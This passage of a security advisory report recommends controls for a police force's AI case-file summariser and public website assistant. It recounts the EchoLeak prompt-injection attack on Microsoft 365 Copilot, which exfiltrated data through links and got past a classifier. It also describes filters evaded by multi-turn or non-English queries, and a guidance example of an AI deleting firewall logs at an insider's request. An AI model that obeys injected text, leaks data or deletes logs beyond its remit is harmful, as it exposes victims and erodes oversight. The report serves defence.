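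The NCSC similarly advised on 20 August 2026 that organisations should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). This interim advice concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. The NCSC was still preparing formal guidance to replace it.

Earlier guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, is stricter. The NCSC and agencies in three other countries helped write it, and it recommends agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Searching case files is plainly sensitive, so there is good reason to keep the summariser to a fixed sequence, in which the application retrieves documents and the model writes an answer, rather than let the model plan its own investigation.

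### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how attackers can use prompt injection to steal data from a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider needed only to send an employee one crafted email. When Copilot later used the email to answer a question, the model could follow the instructions in it and collect private data from the employee's other material. The attack got past a Microsoft classifier designed to detect prompt injection and a measure that removed links.

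According to Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, the private data escaped because the hidden instructions made the model put it into a link to the attacker's server, which would record whatever the address contained. He says such theft is possible whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. A police summariser can't avoid private data or hostile text, so a force has to stop it from sending data out.

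Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

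A different Copilot fault, which involved no attacker, appeared in January 2026. Organisations can set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential", but a coding error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the fault on 21 January and that Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The error didn't affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent emails may include the messages they reply to.

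The known harm is small. Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a critical online article. If so, the ordinary permissions worked but the extra rule for AI failed. That failure could still matter to a force that had used labels to keep informant emails away from a language model altogether. Forces like Surrey and Sussex, which allow Copilot but restrict what goes into it, should test such rules themselves after each major update.

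Even when the rule worked, it let Copilot reveal that confidential material existed. After the fix, the writer at Office365ITPros asked Copilot about an invented project he had mentioned in a confidential email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. In a police force, that reply would have confirmed that a sealed case existed.

### Filtering what comes out

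An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. It might look for phone numbers, names on a protected list or long passages copied from a file. This can catch mistakes, such as a witness's phone number in a summary for court. It works less well against someone trying to get round it.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks answers sharing eight consecutive tokens (words or word parts) with a source. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens or more. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A model can reveal where a witness lives without copying a sentence from the file. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, so the figure might differ for Marlshire's model.

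Filters on questions also miss some attempts to extract data. One filter that Liu and colleagues reviewed blocked such attempts in English but missed 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A force that tested its filter only in English might not notice this weakness.

Stricter filtering also makes answers worse. In one study in the survey, dropping passages outside a safe range of similarity to the question reduced copying, but it also lowered the score for how closely answers matched reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13. Replacing names and other identifying details made another system up to 35% worse at finding the right documents. Only 21 of the 118 studies mainly measured whether protected content leaked, so a supplier can truthfully cite research on protection that tested something else.

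False alarms can outnumber real leaks even when a filter seems accurate. Suppose 20 of Marlshire's 10,000 answers contain something restricted. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 19 leaks, miss one and block about 200 harmless answers, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. Officers might stop using the summariser if it blocked so many harmless answers, so Marlshire should measure both kinds of error on its own documents before choosing a setting.

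Some output controls cause almost no false alarms. For example, the summariser's screen can show plain text and block outside images and links. Images need particular care because a browser usually loads them without a click, and the request sends out the image's web address and any data in it. Egress control on the application's server wouldn't stop this because the request comes from the detective's computer. The application can still link to case files if it builds the links from a fixed list of internal addresses.

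When a request fails, the detective sees "Something went wrong" and a reference number, while the details go into a log for engineers. The message should be the same whether access was denied or the file is missing, because different messages would reveal that a restricted file exists.

### Tools and approvals

A malfunctioning or misled model can do only what its tools allow, so each tool should be as narrow as Marlshire's read-only records interface. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes software that shows a model only the tools its user may use, then checks permission again when the model calls one. The second check blocks calls to tools the model wasn't shown, whose names it might invent or pick up from a hostile document. Lee and Lee found that models given only written instructions made unauthorised calls in 48.5–68.5% of tests. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut the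 rate to 4–37%, and the software cut it to zero.

Hiding tools from the assistant doesn't help if a permitted tool returns too much. In the trade-document tests, hiding tools left 54 leaks, compared with 56 for instructions alone. Marlshire therefore has to limit both which tools the assistant can use and which fields each tool returns.

Checking a model's output before acting on it can also help. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had models write database queries for users with different permissions. When a separate step compared each query with the access policy, fewer forbidden queries got through and refusals were more likely to be correct. This check is a useful extra layer, but the database should still enforce the permissions itself.

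If Marlshire later lets an assistant send emails or update cases, a person should approve each action that is hard to reverse. ASD's ACSC says the system's designers or operators, not the AI, must decide which actions need approval. The approver should see the actual recipient and the full text of the email, because a model that has followed a hostile instruction might also write a misleading description of the action.

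Approval checks can also raise false alarms. Lee and Lee made 84 changes to the wording of a data-sharing agreement, of which 69 loosened its protections and 15 had no effect. Under a narrow reading, their review rule missed 33 of the changes that loosened protections and needlessly flagged two of those that had no effect. Under a broad reading, it missed none but flagged all 15 that had no effect. Under both readings, the rule also missed six other changes that left the wording alone but gave a confidential field a less sensitive label. The researchers designed the changes to expose such gaps, so the figures don't measure how often the gaps occur in practice.

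Marlshire's filter depends on labels in the same way. Anyone who could change a file's label from "sealed" to "open" could bypass the filter without changing its rules. Only the sealed team should be able to approve that change, and the assistant should have no tool for making it.

### Protecting the log

David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. If a detective's account suddenly tries to open 30 sealed files, a thief may be using the account, or the detective may have opened a document containing an injection.

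The ordinary software around the model should write the log, and the model should have no tool that can alter it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an AI system that installs software updates. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The guidance advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

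A log that stores every retrieved passage can defeat the permission filter, because an engineer who reads it to investigate a slow reply may see the informant's report. Marlshire could instead log each passage's reference and version, and leave the text in the records system under its usual permissions. The questions and answers may still be sensitive, so only the case team and a few vetted reviewers should be able to read entries about a sealed case. The force would also need to keep old versions of its files, or a defence lawyer couldn't find out what text the model had received.

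### The public website assistant

Unlike the internal summariser, the website assistant doesn't need access to confidential records. Its users are anonymous, so by the rule David C recommends, it should have no more access than a stranger. If its index contains only approved articles and it has no tool for reaching police records, a successful prompt injection can't reveal a witness's address. The assistant might still give false or offensive advice under the force's name, which is a much smaller problem but a good reason to test it.

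Marlshire's plan to let victims ask about their cases would make filtering harder, because the assistant wouldn't know who was typing. A violent man might enter his partner's name and date of birth to find out whether she has reported him. He would learn that she had even if the assistant replied only, "I can't discuss that case with you." Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's advice never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data, but here even a single fact could put someone in danger.

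The force can offer updates without involving the model. The assistant could direct everyone who asks to the same secure page, whether or not they have a case. After a strong identity check, ordinary software would show a short update that an officer had approved, such as "We are reviewing CCTV". The page would read from a small store of these updates that has no connection to the case files. Victims couldn't ask follow-up questions, so some would still ring 101, and the number of calls to Marlshire would fall by less than it had hoped. The force would also need to ask each victim whether online updates are safe for them, because an abusive partner may know their passwords or read their phone.
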